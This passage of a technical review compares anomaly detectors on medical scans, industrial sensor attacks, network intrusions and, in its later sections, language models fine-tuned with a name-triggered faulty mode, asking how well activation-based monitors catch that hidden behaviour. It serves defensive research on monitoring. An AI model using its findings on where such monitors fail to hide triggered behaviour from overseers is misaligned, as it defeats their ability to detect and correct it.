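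The improvement with 12 scans is less certain than Githinji and colleagues suggest. They call it highly significant, but they tested 3,000 resamples of the same scans, which makes even small differences look significant. The 95% intervals for the AUROC, 0.77–0.91 and 0.84–0.95, overlap. Also, all the healthy scans came from one of the dataset's three collections, so the error may partly reflect differences between collections, much like the effect of scanners in MIDOG.

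### No test on a biological continuum

None of these medical studies tests detectors on a known biological continuum. OASIS-3 includes people at intermediate stages of cognitive decline, but Gutbrod and colleagues excluded them to make the classes more distinct, keeping only healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. This removed the data most likely to connect the two groups.

The Jurkat cells, whose activations form a cylinder, would allow such a test. One could fit several detectors to the living cells and score the dead ones, which lie off the cylinder. One could also leave the S stage out of training and treat it as the anomaly. If its activations fall between those of G1 and G2, a single Gaussian should score them as normal, while a nearest-neighbour detector should flag them if the gap is wide enough.

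### Industrial faults that look normal to an autoencoder

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) shows that reconstruction error is not always the right choice of detector for normal data on a manifold. This is a counterexample to half of a simple rule, which is to use reconstruction error for manifolds and distances to class means for clusters. Apartsin and Aperstein tested detectors on sensor data recorded at three industrial testbeds during real attacks. WADI distributes water, SWaT treats it, and HAI combines several processes, including a boiler and a turbine.

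Each record was cut into windows of 60 readings, and every sensor in a window was described by six numbers, such as its mean and range. An attack window counts as *difficult* if no sensor's mean is unusually far from its normal value. A difficult window might combine a flow and a pressure that are each common but never occur together in normal operation.

For the difficult windows in WADI, the residual from a flat subspace and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder both had an AUROC of 0.43. By either measure, these windows were no farther from the normal surface than ordinary ones. A second autoencoder was trained in a way that encouraged its codes to form a mixture of Gaussians, one for each operating regime of the plant. A density model fitted to those codes reached an AUROC of 0.74.

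The difficult faults appear to lie on the manifold of normal data, so a detector needs the density of that data to find them. Whether reconstruction error is justified therefore depends on where the anomalies lie, as well as on whether the normal data form a manifold.

The three values come from one training run and 19 attack windows. With so few anomalies, each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.06, so 0.43 is compatible with chance. Apartsin and Aperstein also report averages over five runs on all three systems:

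| Score | WADI | HAI | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.475 | 0.695 | 0.965 |
| Density of the codes | 0.694 | 0.802 | 0.952 |
| Difficult windows | 19 | 167 | 38 |

Density was better on WADI and HAI, and reconstruction was slightly better on SWaT. All 38 difficult windows in SWaT come from a single attack that every method detected well, so the SWaT result is weak evidence about faults in general.

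The type of fault also mattered within WADI. On the easy windows, where at least one sensor's mean was clearly abnormal, a plain autoencoder scored 0.91 and the density-based detector 0.85. On the difficult windows, the autoencoder scored 0.43 and the density-based detector 0.69, although the normal data were the same.

### Averaged windows and overlapping regimes

To show why reconstruction fails, Apartsin and Aperstein created 1,000 artificial anomalies by averaging two normal WADI windows from different regimes. The AUROC was 0.08 for reconstruction error and 0.72 for density. An AUROC of 0.08 means that the autoencoder usually rebuilt the averages better than real normal windows.

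The value of 0.08 exaggerates the effect of the regimes. If normal windows deviate randomly and independently from the surface, averaging two of them halves the expected squared error of a linear autoencoder, even when both come from the same regime. Averaging windows within one regime would be a useful control. The density result is more convincing, because the average of two windows from one regime would usually lie closer to its dense centre than the windows themselves and so look more normal.

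Density scoring had its largest advantage over reconstruction on WADI, where the normal regimes overlapped most. Their silhouette score was 0.06, compared with 0.08 on HAI and 0.29 on SWaT. This result does not support a rule that density scoring requires clear clusters. Apartsin and Aperstein found that mixtures of 22 to 25 Gaussians described the data best, which they take as evidence of many regimes. But fitting a curved surface also takes many Gaussians, just as a sparse autoencoder divides a circle into many pieces. Their density score works in either case, because it approximates the density with up to 80 Gaussians and does not depend on gaps between them.

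The complete detector fits separate densities to groups of correlated sensors, because a fault in one pump barely changes the density estimated for a whole plant. This raised the AUROC for difficult windows to 0.80 on WADI and 0.85 on HAI. Under a stricter definition of difficulty, which excludes windows where any of the six numbers is abnormal, it scored 0.68 on HAI, compared with 0.62 for the best simpler method. On WADI, it roughly tied with Isolation Forest, an older method that doesn't use learned codes. Apartsin and Aperstein developed the grouping on these three systems and recommend testing it on others.

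### When training is meant to create the clusters

Forcing codes into clusters does not guarantee that distances between them will help detect anomalies. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz (2026), in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection*, trained variational autoencoders on computer and network activity to detect intrusions. An extra loss pulled each code towards the nearest of eight learned centres and pushed the centres apart. They compared reconstruction error and distance to the nearest centre as anomaly scores, using the same training for both.

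| Dataset | Reconstruction error | Distance to nearest centre | Reconstruction error, no centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFA-LD | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

The values are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, averaged over three runs. Reconstruction error scored higher on two datasets, and distance scored higher on the third.

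In the runs that Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz inspected, the eight clusters never formed. For each type of attack, between 98% and 100% of the codes, including those for the normal data tested with it, gathered around one centre. This can happen because the loss is low when codes are close to any centre, even if the network doesn't use the others. Distance to the nearest centre therefore carries little information, whereas reconstruction error still compares the output with the input. The codes were least tightly packed on UNSW-NB15, the one dataset where distance worked better than reconstruction error.

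These results do not contradict those from WADI, because Apartsin and Aperstein fitted a detailed density to codes that remained spread out, while the intrusion detector measured distance to what was effectively a single point. A quick count of the codes assigned to each centre would have revealed the problem before any test on anomalies.

### Language models with a faulty mode

In language models, the anomaly may be how a model arrives at an answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a "Bob" group. The tasks included arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text, comparing city populations and answering science questions.

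The researchers fitted detectors to activations from easy questions with four Alice names. They then tested whether the detectors could separate Bob prompts from Alice prompts on hard questions with new names. For Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a single Gaussian to all the normal activations in a layer.

The table gives the AUROC of scores combined across layers. An asterisk marks tasks where the model had not learned to behave differently for the two groups, and a dash marks a missing result.

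| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583* | 0.517* |
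| Logical inference | 0.513 | 0.558* | 0.532* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* | 0.365* |

Detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic and often close to chance on the other tasks. The local outlier factor averaged 0.846 across tasks on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, slightly higher than Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.816 and 0.741.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded tasks where a model had not learned the faulty behaviour, but their averages for the local outlier factor match those of the full columns, including the entries marked with asterisks. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have results for both, the local outlier factor averaged 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. Llama is therefore harder to monitor on these tasks, mainly because of the population questions.

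With Mistral on modular addition, the detector separated Alice and Bob prompts almost perfectly although the model barely treated them differently, so the detector may have responded to the names themselves. Detection was also easier on most tasks when the researchers used only one name for each group. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model's activations differ between the two sets of prompts, but faulty reasoning may not be the cause.

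### Agreement between detectors

Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor make very different assumptions about normal data, but their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. A score that counts sparse autoencoder entries never active on normal prompts had a correlation of 0.99 with Mahalanobis distance. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between very easy and very hard tasks, so it could hide small but consistent differences between detectors. Still, AUROC depended far more on the task than on the shape a detector assumed for normal data.

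The experiment cannot show whether a particular shape favours a particular detector, because Johnston and colleagues did not measure the intrinsic dimension, clusters or density of the normal activations. They measured only how far apart the two groups of prompts were:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance of both groups together. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their means accounts for *S*/4 of the total variance, so an *S* of 0.1 corresponds to only 2.5%. A small shift can be enough for detection if normal activations vary little in its direction. Because computing *S* requires examples of the anomaly, it can explain a detector's performance afterwards but cannot help choose a detector in advance.

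Scores based on *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, correlated less strongly (0.60) with Mahalanobis distance on activations. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two did not improve the results.

### An order of checks

The normal data are the natural starting point, since inspecting them requires no anomalies. The inspection should cover density peaks, local dimension and the spread within classes at every layer a detector might use, with healthy data kept separate from known anomalies. It should also note the number of classes, because with only two or three, scores based on class probabilities and relative Mahalanobis distance use only a few directions of the activation space.

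It also helps to check whether a score stays stable on new normal data. Apartsin and Aperstein fitted their residual score to the first 80% of the normal training record and applied it to the rest. The score's 95th percentile rose more than fivefold on WADI, where reconstruction later proved useless, but changed by less than 20% on HAI and SWaT. Three systems are too few to establish a threshold, but a large rise is a warning that the score will produce false alarms.

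The next step is to run a few detectors with different assumptions, such as class-wise Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, a residual score and a density model, on more than one layer. Disagreements between them can help show how an input is unusual. A high residual points to an input off the normal surface, while a normal residual with low density points to a sparsely populated part of it. If all the detectors rank inputs in nearly the same order, another detector on the same activations is unlikely to help, and a different layer or kind of feature is more promising.

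The last step is to validate on the kinds of anomaly expected in use and report results for each kind separately. A hospital would use unfamiliar diseases imaged on its own scanners, and a test of a language model would use faulty answers to prompts that otherwise resemble normal ones, including in their names and difficulty. With 100 independent anomalies and many more normal inputs, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.03, so smaller collections can reveal only large differences between detectors. Anomalies used to choose a layer or set weights should not count in the final test. Validation results should take priority over a conflicting choice suggested by the geometry, because measurements of normal data do not show where anomalies will fall.
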